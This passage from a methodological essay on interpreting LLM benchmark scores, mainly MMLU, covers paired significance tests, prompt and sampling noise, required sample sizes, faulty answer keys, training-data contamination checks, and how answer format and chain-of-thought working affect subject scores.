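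Pairing also works for comparing one model under two conditions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, GPT-5 answered 433 questions in both English and Persian. It got 34 right only in English and 28 right only in Persian, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study didn't test differences between individual exam subjects because each subject had only 19 to 50 questions, which made its score uncertain by 10 to 15 points.

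Paired tests require a record of every answer, which many developers don't publish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Disputes* provides one for 144 models on all 346 questions in that subject. The top model scored 80.3% and the second 78.9%, a difference of five questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on many thousands of model pairs, that the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. That is 2.1 points here, so the leader isn't clearly ahead of any of the next seven models. But several of those are versions of the same Llama 2 model and may give the same answers more often than usual. A paired test could then detect smaller gaps than the rule suggests.

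When more than two models are compared, paired tests can give each model a range of possible ranks. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) count how many models are significantly better than a given model and how many are significantly worse. If four of the other 14 models are significantly better and six are significantly worse, the model ranks between fifth and ninth. Their method uses Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

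### Variation from prompts and repeated answers

The standard error so far covers only the choice of questions. A score also depends on the prompt. Because all the questions in a subject share the same worked examples, an unlucky set could lower the whole subject's score, and adding test questions would not average this out. If the choice of prompt moves scores by a standard deviation s, then

total SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + s²)

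If s is 3 points, the standard error for US Foreign Policy rises only from 4.6 to 5.5 points. For Professional Law it rises from 1.2 to 3.2 points, so the interval for that subject may be much too narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy was often similar across formats, but UnifiedQA's fell by several points when they removed a marker from the end of the input.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analyzed results for 15 models, 100 prompt wordings and 100 questions from each MMLU subject. Differences between models varied more across questions, and across subjects, than across prompt wordings. Statistical tests separated several groups of models in Clinical Knowledge, but almost all the models were statistically equivalent in Virology.

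The results come from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), which concludes that no single prompt is best for a subject. An evaluator who wants to reduce this noise should therefore average over several wordings and several sets of examples.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may answer the same question differently each time, which adds more noise to its score. Letter scoring avoids this because it uses the model's probabilities directly. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask each question several times and average the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gap that a paired comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the remaining noise.

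### Dropping noisy subjects

Developers also use MMLU during training, for instance to choose between two sets of training data. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) ranks the subjects by how useful they are for such decisions, measured as the ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, relative to the average score. Noise is the variation in score among the last saved copies of a model in training.

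The best 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than all 57. Small models trained on different data also predicted the ranking of larger ones 2.6% more accurately with those 16 subjects than with the whole test.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that noisy subjects may have faulty questions. An earlier check found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would put about seven subjects on both lists, and would put ten or more on both about 8% of the time, so the overlap is weak evidence.

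Miller, and Bowyer and colleagues, want to know how precise a given score is, whereas Heineman and colleagues want a total that ranks models well. Their selection of subjects is useful for ranking, but it leaves out 41 subjects that someone looking for a model's weaknesses would need. A subject may also have a low ratio only because all the models tested were equally bad at it.

### How many questions a subject needs

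An evaluator can work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% significance level. For two subjects with n questions each and true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the requirement is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

The gap is written as a fraction here, so 10 points is 0.10. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Accuracies near 50% need the most questions, about (200 / gap in points)² per subject. Detecting a 10-point gap therefore takes about 400 questions per subject, and a 5-point gap about 1,600.

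The table gives slightly more exact figures. The last column applies to two models answering the same questions and uses Wang's rule of thumb, which halves the number.

| True gap | Questions per subject, two subjects | Questions, two models on one subject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 50 |
| 15 points | 170 | 90 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 |

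A gap between two of MMLU's smallest subjects can therefore be detected reliably only if it is about 20 points or more. For two subjects of the median size, 173 questions, the threshold is about 15 points. Reliably detecting GPT-3's 5.1-point gap between two levels of mathematics would take about 1,300 questions at each level, according to the full formula. MMLU has 100 questions at one level and 378 at the other.

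Testing a model on only some of a large subject's questions saves money. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) found that results from 200 MMLU-Pro questions per subject correlated at 0.92 with results from the full set. That is good enough for a rough profile, but 200 questions per subject can still only show gaps of about 14 points or more between two subjects.

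Correcting for many comparisons requires still more questions. Bonferroni's correction for 57 tests replaces 1.96 with 3.33 in the constant, so each comparison needs about 2.2 times as many.

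## Checking for wrong answer keys and questions seen in training

About one MMLU question in 15 is unclear, has no single correct option or has a wrong answer in the key. These questions cluster in a few subjects, so they distort subject scores far more than the overall score. Contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, also distorts scores, usually upwards. Many MMLU questions appear in the web text that developers train on, but the evidence on which subjects this affects most is weak.

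### Five kinds of fault

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects, and published the results as MMLU-Redux. For each question, the experts first judged whether the question was clear, then whether the options were clear, and then how many options were correct. If exactly one was correct, they compared it with the answer key. They consulted the original source of a question when they could find it, but were free to disagree with it.

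A question can fail at any of these steps, which gives five kinds of fault. The examples come from Gema and colleagues. The football question must have been made up as an illustration, because that season ended after MMLU came out, and the ocean question probably was too.

| Fault | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include | 2.47% |
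| Unclear options | A question about the largest ocean lists "Atlantic" and "Ocean" as separate options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | A question asks who won the 2020–21 Champions League, but Chelsea is not among the options | 0.62% |
| Several correct options | A Formal Logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer key | The key to a Virology question recommends army teams as the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks | 1.42% |

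The shares add up to 6.49%. This estimate weights each subject by its number of questions, so it depends heavily on Professional Law. That subject has 1,534 questions, and the experts found 18 faulty ones among the 100 they checked. It therefore accounts for about 30% of the estimated faulty questions in MMLU.

The fault rates differ enormously between subjects:

| Faulty questions out of 100 | Subjects |
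|---|---|
| 57 | Virology |
| 26 | Logical Fallacies |
| 25 | College Chemistry |
| 10–18 | Professional Law, Human Sexuality, Business Ethics, Formal Logic, Human Aging, Global Facts, Machine Learning, Miscellaneous |
| 5–9 | nine subjects, including Abstract Algebra and Astronomy |
| 1–4 | 28 subjects |
| 0 | nine subjects, including College Physics and High School Geography |

The kinds of fault also differ between subjects. The experts found 107 wrong keys, about half of them in Virology (33) and College Chemistry (21). Many of the Virology questions come from quizzes for a textbook, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the students made mistakes when copying them. In College Chemistry, some questions ran over several lines in the source. Part of the question became option A, the other options moved down a letter, and the original option D was lost. If the key still gave the original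 letter, it was wrong. In Business Ethics and Human Aging, every fault was an unclear question.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as a fault. Three annotators judged five of the subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in Formal Logic and 0.95 in College Chemistry, but only 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality. The Virology value corresponds to agreement on about 84% of the questions. Other experts might therefore have found a somewhat different figure from 57%, but Virology would almost certainly still have had the most faults.

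### The effect on a subject profile

Suppose a share e of a subject's questions is faulty, and a model has an accuracy of s on the sound questions and g on the faulty ones. Then

score = (1 − e) × s + e × g

A model that is equally good at every subject might score 95% on sound questions and 25% on faulty ones. It would then score 95% in High School Geography, which has no known faults, 55% in Virology, and about 90% on MMLU as a whole. The faulty questions would lower its total score by less than 5 points, but they would make it look 40 points weaker in virology than in geography when it is equally good at both.

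Real models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all Virology questions and 91% on those without errors. Gema and colleagues rescored ten leading models this way, and the table shows their average scores for four subjects.

| Subject | Faulty out of 100 | Score on all questions | Score on sound questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 58.2% | 90.7% | +32.5 |
| College Chemistry | 25 | 59.2% | 71.4% | +12.2 |
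| Logical Fallacies | 26 | 88.8% | 96.9% | +8.1 |
| Professional Law | 18 | 69.3% | 68.9% | −0.4 |

The size of the change also depends on the kind of fault. Logical Fallacies has about as many faults as College Chemistry, but most of its faults are unclear questions, where a good model can often still work out the expected answer. In Professional Law, 11 of the 18 faulty questions have more than one correct option, one of which is in the key, and only two have a wrong key.

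Wrong keys distort scores the most, and they lower strong models' scores more than weak ones'. A model that guesses still gets a quarter of these questions right, while a model that knows every answer gets none, so wrong keys make models look more alike than they are. They also limit the best models' scores. A model that got every sound MMLU question right and a third of the faulty ones would score 95.7%. The highest score that Li and colleagues measured in 2026 was 94.4%, so faulty questions could account for most of the errors the best models still make.

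### Rescored results that cannot be right

Some of the rescored figures are impossible if the original and rescored results come from the same answers. GPT-4's 43% on the sound Human Sexuality questions is 36 correct answers out of 83. The full subject has 131 questions, so even if GPT-4 had answered the other 48 correctly, its total would have been 84, or 64%, below its reported 91%.

College Chemistry has the same problem, and the arithmetic is simpler because the experts checked all 100 questions. GPT-4 Turbo's score is 53% on the full set and 76% on the 75 sound questions. But 76% of 75 is 57 correct answers, four more than the 53 it supposedly got on all 100.

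The two sets of scores probably come from separate test runs. The scores on all questions are HELM's. Gema and colleagues say the model answers they analysed came from a HELM release of 15 May 2024, but the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their comparison dates from 20 June, so at least some of the answers must have another source. A run with many missing answers would explain GPT-4's 43%, much as blocked answers probably explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's 37% on the full subject, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

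The changes in rank are also less dramatic than they look. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in Virology on all questions and first on the sound ones, but the first ranking includes dozens of models and the second only ten. Among those ten, Llama ranked eighth on all questions and tied with three others for first on the sound ones, with 40 of 43 correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell from first to fifth, answered 39 correctly.

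The main result for Virology does not depend on these details. All ten models gained between 26 and 36 points there, far more than differences between runs would normally produce.

### GPT-3's scores reconsidered

GPT-3 scored lowest in College Chemistry, which is also one of the three subjects with the most faults. If GPT-3 had done as well on the sound chemistry questions as it did on MMLU overall (43.9%) and had guessed on the 25 faulty ones, it would have scored about 39%. If it had instead got every faulty question wrong, it would still have scored 33%. It actually scored 26%, so the faults can explain part of the gap between its chemistry score and its overall score, but probably not all of it.

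The claim that chemistry was GPT-3's worst subject is less certain. GPT-3's accuracy on the sound questions was about 26% if it guessed on the faulty ones, and about 35% if it got them all wrong. The second figure is higher than its scores in physics and elementary mathematics.

Virology may have been one of GPT-3's better subjects, despite its score of about 46%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two Virology scores imply that it got about 37% of the faulty questions right. If GPT-3 got between 25% and 37% of them right, its accuracy on the sound questions was between 58% and 74%, compared with a score of 69% in its best subject. This is only an estimate, but the faults may well have affected the interpretation of GPT-3's Virology score more than that of its College Chemistry score.

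Bad questions can't explain GPT-3's general weakness in calculation or its low score in Moral Scenarios. The experts found no faults in College Physics, one in High School Mathematics, and only three each in High School Physics, Elementary Mathematics and Moral Scenarios.

An evaluator who uses MMLU today can leave out the questions that MMLU-Redux marks as faulty, but 8,342 test questions remain unchecked. Gema and colleagues also tried using language models to find faulty questions. Claude 3 Opus, with relevant Wikipedia paragraphs added to the prompt, caught 83% of them, but most of the questions it flagged were fine. A model of that generation could at best list questions for experts to check. Moving to MMLU-Pro doesn't fully solve the problem, because it reuses MMLU questions, including some faulty ones.

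### The original check for memorised questions

If a model has memorised a question and its answer, its score may overstate its knowledge of the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised parts of MMLU. A model assigns high probability to text it has memorised, so they calculated the average log probability that GPT-3 assigned to the questions in each subject, without the answers. If memorisation had raised the scores, GPT-3 should have been more accurate in subjects whose questions had a higher average log probability.

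Across the 57 subjects, GPT-3 tended to be less accurate where the questions were more predictable to it. The correlation between predictability and accuracy was −0.43 with zero-shot prompts and −0.56 with few-shot prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had probably not memorised the exact questions. They added that most of the questions came from PDFs or websites with the answers on a separate page, which would make it harder to learn the two together.

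This check could only have detected large-scale memorisation, because it has one data point per subject. Suppose GPT-3 had memorised ten of the 100 questions in a subject where it would otherwise have scored 40%. Its score would have risen to 46%, but the average log probability would have moved towards zero by only about a tenth. Differences in style between subjects could easily hide such a change. For example, mathematics questions use many stock phrases, so their wording may be easy to predict even when the answers are hard to find. That alone could produce a negative correlation. Comparing questions within a subject would have been a better test.

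### Searching training text for copies

A more direct method is to search the training text. Most developers keep their training text private, but several large collections are public. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched three of them for 1,000 MMLU questions. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in a collection.

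| Collection | Text up to | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 13.2% | 5.9% | 0% |
| DCLM-baseline | 2022 | 27.7% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Common Crawl, one crawl | January 2025 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

The rate for the Pile casts some doubt on the original conclusion about GPT-3. MMLU came out in September 2020, so most of the copies in the Pile were probably the practice pages the students took the questions from. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different collection, but that collection also included a lot of web text from before MMLU's release. GPT-3 could therefore have seen some of the questions in training, even if it hadn't seen the test itself.

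Xu and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the answers appeared next to the questions. Across all the tests they examined, 82.6% of the contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline came with the correct answer in the same form. If that share holds for MMLU, a model trained on DCLM-baseline could have seen about 23% of MMLU's questions together with their answers. A model that would otherwise score 60% would gain about 9 points if it had memorised all of them. The actual gain is probably smaller, because models don't memorise everything in their training text.

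The search finds only exact matches, so it misses questions that are reworded or even just capitalized differently. A match shows that a model could have learned the answer, but doesn't prove that it did.

Xu and colleagues report one rate for the whole of MMLU. They sampled questions in proportion to subject size, so the smallest subjects have only about seven sampled questions each. Their search tool is public, so an evaluator could check every question in a subject. A 40-word question contains roughly 30 strings of 50 characters, and one search of DCLM-baseline takes about 1.7 seconds, so checking all 100 questions of a small subject would take about an hour and a half.

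### An audit of six models by subject

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports contamination by subject. It audits six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, with three methods. The methods are useful, but the results support much less than the paper concludes.

**Web search.** Reddy and Karmakar looked up 513 questions, nine from each subject, with a search engine. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, and the highest rate was 66.7%, in Philosophy.

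Philosophy's rate of 66.7% is six of nine questions, with a 95% Wilson interval of 35% to 88%. Six is too many to attribute to chance, even for the highest of 57 subjects, so Philosophy questions are probably online more often than average. The 44.4% rates in Marketing, Conceptual Physics and two other subjects are less convincing. Each is four of nine questions, and if every subject had the same true rate of 13.8%, we would expect one or two of the 57 to reach four or more.

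The web search also can't show how much contamination raises scores. Reddy and Karmakar estimate a gain of 5.4 points in STEM, but they calculated it by multiplying the accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

If a model relies on remembering the exact wording of a question, its accuracy should fall when the wording changes. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways, once in different words and once with the main people or things described instead of named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% on the questions that used descriptions. The largest falls, of 19.8 points, were in Professional Law and Moral Scenarios.

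A fall like this can have causes other than memorisation. An indirect description adds a step to the question, and a rewrite can change the correct answer. Both risks are especially high in legal cases and moral dilemmas, where the answer may depend on a single detail. Each subject also had only about 16 questions, so chance could explain part of a fall. To separate memorisation from added difficulty, human experts would need to confirm that the new versions have the same answer and are no harder.

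In **masking**, the evaluator hides one wrong option, tells the model which option is correct and asks it to fill in the hidden text. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces one word for word has probably seen the question. Five of the six models reproduced the hidden option for 13% to 21% of the questions.

Even this result needs a comparison, because some options are easy to deduce. In Moral Scenarios, each option combines two verdicts, so a model can work out the fourth option from the other three. The evaluator should therefore run the same test on newly written questions and count only the difference between the two results.

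The audit's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence. It also counts questions where the model produced half the words in the hidden option, or correctly filled in one missing word in the question itself, which a good reader can often do from the context.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a fault in the scoring. It got 29% of the original questions right, barely above chance, while the other five models scored between 53% and 83%. It also reproduced no hidden option exactly and filled in no missing word, but had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that DeepSeek-R1 memorised the meaning of the questions without their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program may have checked the long chain of thought the model writes before answering, instead of its final answer. The program would then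 find few correct letters and no exact matches, but many overlapping words.

### Wrong keys as a test for contamination

Faulty questions can help detect contamination. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in Professional Law and Formal Logic, and suggested that the models might have memorised MMLU's answers. But these two subjects are poor tests for memorisation because most of their faulty questions have several correct options, so a model can easily match the answer key without having seen it.

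The 54 questions with wrong keys in Virology and College Chemistry would better test whether a model saw MMLU in training. A model that knows the subject should avoid the recorded answer, while one that guesses should choose it about a quarter of the time. If a model chose it for more than about 37% of these questions, guessing would be an unlikely explanation. The model could still have chosen wrong options because they were plausible, so its results would have to be compared with those of other models. The test would also detect only copies of MMLU. A model that had memorised the original textbook quiz would give the quiz's correct answer, which would be marked wrong under MMLU's key.

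### Rewritten tests and the size of the effect

Test builders can also replace the questions. MMLU-CF, from December 2024, is a version of MMLU rebuilt under strict rules against contamination. According to Reddy and Karmakar, models scored lower on it and their ranking changed. The scores may have fallen only because the new questions are harder. The change in ranking is more informative, since extra difficulty should affect similar models in similar ways. Neither result shows in which of the 57 subjects contamination had raised scores most. New questions also don't remove any advantage a model has from practising the multiple-choice format.

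For a single subject, an evaluator can estimate how much contamination raised a model's score by comparing its accuracy on questions that have copies online with its accuracy on questions that don't. The comparison also needs a second model that is unlikely to have seen the copies, because widely circulated questions may be easier. Suppose the tested model scores 90% on the copied questions and 75% on the rest, while the second model scores 70% and 60%. Ten points of the tested model's 15-point gap then reflect easier questions, and the other five may come from contamination. If 28% of the subject's questions have copies, contamination would have raised the subject score by about 1.4 points.

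## Finding out why a subject scores low

When chance, wrong answer keys and memorised questions can't explain a low subject score, an evaluator can test other explanations. The questions may be hard for every model, which can be checked by comparing models. The answer format may be confusing, or the model may need to write out its working, so the evaluator can change the format or allow working. The subject may also depend on a skill that its name doesn't suggest, such as reading diagrams, which can be checked by relabelling the questions. Experiments with other models suggest that MMLU's format contributed to GPT-3's low scores in Moral Scenarios, where one letter combined two verdicts, and in mathematics, where the model had no room for working.

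### Comparing models on the same subjects

If a model scores 50% in chemistry and other models with similar overall scores do too, the chemistry questions are probably hard. If the other models score 70% in chemistry, this model is probably unusually weak in the subject.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, found strong evidence that the same subjects are hard for different models. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 615 open-ended questions from business school cases, and a language model graded the answers against checklists drawn from instructors' solutions. Average scores ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations. When the 16 disciplines with at least five questions were ranked by score, the order was nearly the same for all three models.

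Patel and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when the subjects' ranks cancel out completely. For m models and n subjects,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

To get S, the evaluator adds up each subject's ranks across the models, subtracts the average sum from each sum, and adds the squares of these differences. Suppose three models rank four subjects (1, 2, 3, 4), (1, 3, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 4). The rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, with an average of 7.5, so S = 35 and W = 420/540, or 0.78. Three unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.33 on average. Patel and colleagues found a W of 0.79 with partial credit, and 0.89 when an answer counted only if it met every item on the checklist.

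Under the stricter scoring, operations and service management looked like the hardest discipline, instead of marketing and sales. Discipline explained only 3.6% of the variation in scores between questions, while the business case a question came from explained 22%. A discipline can therefore be harder on average for every model and still contain many easy questions.

Splitting a subject's questions into groups can reveal a cause that doesn't show in the average score. In finance, the models scored 85.9% on questions about real companies and 70.9% on questions about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suggest that the training data included the real companies' accounts. If so, the higher score partly reflects familiarity rather than skill in finance.

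To compare models with different totals, an evaluator can subtract each model's overall score first:

relative strength = (model's subject score − its overall score) − (other models' subject score − their overall score)

The table applies this to GPT-3, with the average of Gopher, Chinchilla and LLaMA-I as the comparison. All figures are in percentage points.

| Subject | GPT-3, relative to its overall score | Later models, relative to theirs | Difference |
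|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Mathematics | −14.0 | −26.2 | +12.2 |
| Professional Law | −9.4 | −13.7 | +4.3 |
| US Foreign Policy | +25.1 | +21.2 | +3.9 |
| Moral Scenarios | −17.9 | −21.3 | +3.4 |
| College Chemistry | −17.9 | −18.5 | +0.6 |
| Professional Medicine | −7.9 | +4.5 | −12.4 |

GPT-3 scored lowest in College Chemistry, but the later models were just as far below their own overall scores in that subject. Professional Medicine looks more like a weakness of GPT-3 itself, since the later models did better there than they did overall.

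The figure for Elementary Mathematics is misleading because GPT-3's overall score was only 19 points above chance, which left its subject scores less room to fall below it than the later models had. The comparison works best between models with similar overall scores, such as Chinchilla and LLaMA-I. They did equally badly in Abstract Algebra, which suggests a shared difficulty. Chinchilla scored much lower than LLaMA-I in Moral Scenarios, so the cause there may be specific to Chinchilla.

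### The general factor and its limits

A model that does well in one subject usually does well in others. When this pattern is strong, a single number per model, called a general factor, can summarise most of the differences between models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four close variants, and the main score estimates how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. The paper reports this score separately for mathematics and algorithms, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision.

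Principal component analysis finds the weighted average of the categories that captures the most variation between models. In these published scores, this average, a single general factor, accounts for about 90% of the variation. If the four categories were unrelated, it would account for about 25%.

Much of that 90% comes from testing small, cheap models alongside the largest ones. Among the nine best models, the general factor accounts for only about 68%. The factor is therefore good at separating weak models from strong ones, but less useful for choosing between two strong models.

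*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* makes a similar point with 15 open models. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differs by at most 5 points, the median gap is 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points per subject. Of all 105 possible pairs, 31 (29.5%) rank in the opposite order on science and on "art and sports".

Some of the 4.70 points could be noise, depending on how finely the subjects are divided. With 150 questions per subject, chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 points between two equally good models. With the paper's six broad subject areas, which average roughly 5,500 questions each, the gap would be less than 1 point. The swaps are between two of the broad areas, so they are less likely to be noise, although pairs that are almost tied can swap easily.

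### Questions that are hard only for models

An evaluator needs results from people to tell whether a subject is hard for everyone or all the models share a weakness, because comparing models only with each other can't show which is true.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions without a calculator or other tools. People were least accurate in mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate in vision (84%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% in mathematics and algorithms and 83% in vision on the questions in the final test. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64). Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

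These results rule out the idea that the vision questions are simply harder. But they don't prove that models are worse at vision in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had answered wrong. That selection lowers the models' scores, possibly more in some categories than in others.

Failures shared by many different models still suggest a common limitation. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs. The paper treats this as stronger evidence than errors by one model or one family of models. Someone should check the 461 questions by hand, because a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

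### Changing the format in Moral Scenarios

GPT-3 scored 26% in Moral Scenarios, and many later models did no better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists the results of 77 older open models on all 895 questions. The best scored 63%, but every model from 19th place down scored 27.7% or less, within the range expected from guessing. The scenarios describe everyday situations, and the dataset includes only those on which at least four out of five people agreed, so the questions may be easier than a comparison of models would suggest.

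The question format may also lower the score. Each option combines verdicts on two unrelated scenarios, so a model has to judge both and then choose the letter that matches.

In 2023, Corey Morris, who maintained a website for exploring leaderboard results, split each question in MMLU's moral scenarios task into two yes-or-no questions, which improved accuracy by 37%. In *Remove or modify section related to MMLU's moral scenarios task*, Morris attributed the variation in models' scores to the structure of the answer choices rather than differences in moral judgement, and proposed removing or changing the website's section on the task.

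The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because splitting the questions raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. There is a fairer comparison. If a model judges a single scenario correctly with probability p, and its errors on the two scenarios are independent, then

expected accuracy on pairs = p²

A model that judges 80% of single scenarios correctly should get 64% of the pairs right (0.8 × 0.8). Only a score clearly below 64% would show that the combined format adds difficulty of its own.

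Morris's follow-up experiments avoid this problem by keeping the scenarios in pairs. In one version, the model wrote a short verdict on each scenario instead of choosing a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well as it had on single scenarios, and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. In another version, the models judged each scenario first and then chose a letter, which lowered accuracy slightly. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the answer format, and less of it from judging two scenarios at once.

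These follow-up experiments used only two models, and Morris cautioned that the sample was small. Morris later agreed with a reader that the difference seems to go away with GPT-4. The combined options probably hinder mainly weaker models, which are worse at linking an answer to its letter.

GPT-3 was not part of the experiment. Its score of 26% is what we would expect from a model that judges single scenarios at chance, since 0.51² = 0.26. But a model with reasonable moral judgement that can't combine its verdicts could get the same score, so GPT-3's low score is weak evidence of poor moral judgement.

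Splitting the questions can't fix problems in the underlying data. The scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues built to test models' understanding of morality. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 examples from each of its three parts on moral theories in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024). The utilitarianism part asks which of two situations is more pleasant, and they disagreed with the recorded answer for 19% of the pairs. They also judged that 18% of the examples on deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, required no ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically possible was enough.

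These error rates don't carry over to Moral Scenarios, which uses a different part of ETHICS, on everyday moral judgements. But Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object more broadly that how people think about morality differs from how they behave, and doubt that knowing moral theory leads to moral behaviour. This objection does apply to Moral Scenarios, so even a perfect score would reveal little about how a model acts.

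### Allowing working in mathematics

Under letter scoring, GPT-3 could not write down intermediate results. A person who had to work without writing anything down would also find mathematics much harder than history.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied which questions benefit from a chain of thought. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

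They then tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions, including MMLU. To find the questions that involve calculation, they checked whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. About 10% of the MMLU questions met this condition. The table shows results for five of the models. Each group's gain is its contribution to the total gain divided by its share of the questions.

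| Model | Gain on questions with "=" | Gain on other questions | Share of the total gain from questions with "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 points | 6 points | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 points | 3 points | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 points | 0 points | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 23 points | 2 points | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 points | 1 point | 72% |

Sprague and colleagues conclude that writing out the working makes almost no difference on MMLU questions without an equals sign. That is roughly right for a single question, since most models gained only a few points on these. But there are about nine times as many of them as questions with an equals sign, so the small gains add up. For the median model, only about 62% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign.

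The equals sign is also an imperfect label, because it can appear in the model's response but not in the question. The same question may therefore fall into different groups for different models.

A model can score much higher on a single subject when it writes out its working. In Elementary Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.8% when it answered immediately and 88.4% when it wrote out its working. In High School Mathematics, its score rose from 39.6% to 71.5%. An evaluator who saw only the immediate answers would conclude that the model was bad at school mathematics.

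Sprague and colleagues also tested whether models have trouble choosing the right steps or carrying them out. They used GSM8K, a set of word problems from school mathematics, and had the models write a plan for each problem as a short computer program. Llama 3.1 8B had these scores:

- 20.1% when it answered immediately
- 19.6% when it wrote a plan and then answered immediately
- 78.7% when it wrote a plan and then worked through it
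- 80.3% when a computer ran the plan

Having a plan made no difference until the model or a computer carried it out, so the main difficulty was carrying out the steps. On problems with larger numbers, the model scored 32.4% when it worked through its plan itself and 57.9% when a computer ran the plan.

GPT-3 could state the order of operations correctly but failed to apply it. It may have known many procedures but been unable to carry out several steps within a single prediction. If so, MMLU made it look worse at mathematics than it was, because the test scores only a single prediction for each question.

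The experiments don't show how much GPT-3 would have gained from writing out its working. Llama 2 7B gained only about 5 points on MMLU questions with an equals sign, so a weak model may make too many mistakes in its working to benefit much. On GSM8K, however, the same model rose from 7.7% to 29.0% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-3's mathematics scores would probably have risen with working, but not to the level of Llama 3.1 8B.

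Current models still depend heavily on step-by-step working to calculate. Many have an adjustable level of reasoning effort, which makes it easy to test whether a low score comes from too little working. Kelly and colleagues lowered the effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low. Its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. If a subject's low score barely changes with effort, the cause is more likely to be missing knowledge or misread input than too little working.

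Sprague and colleagues point out that memorised questions can hide this effect. A model that has memorised an answer can give it immediately, so writing out the working appears to add little.

### Labelling questions by the ability they need

A subject's name is a poor guide to the abilities its questions require. Labeling each question by ability lets an evaluator compare accuracy across abilities instead of subjects.

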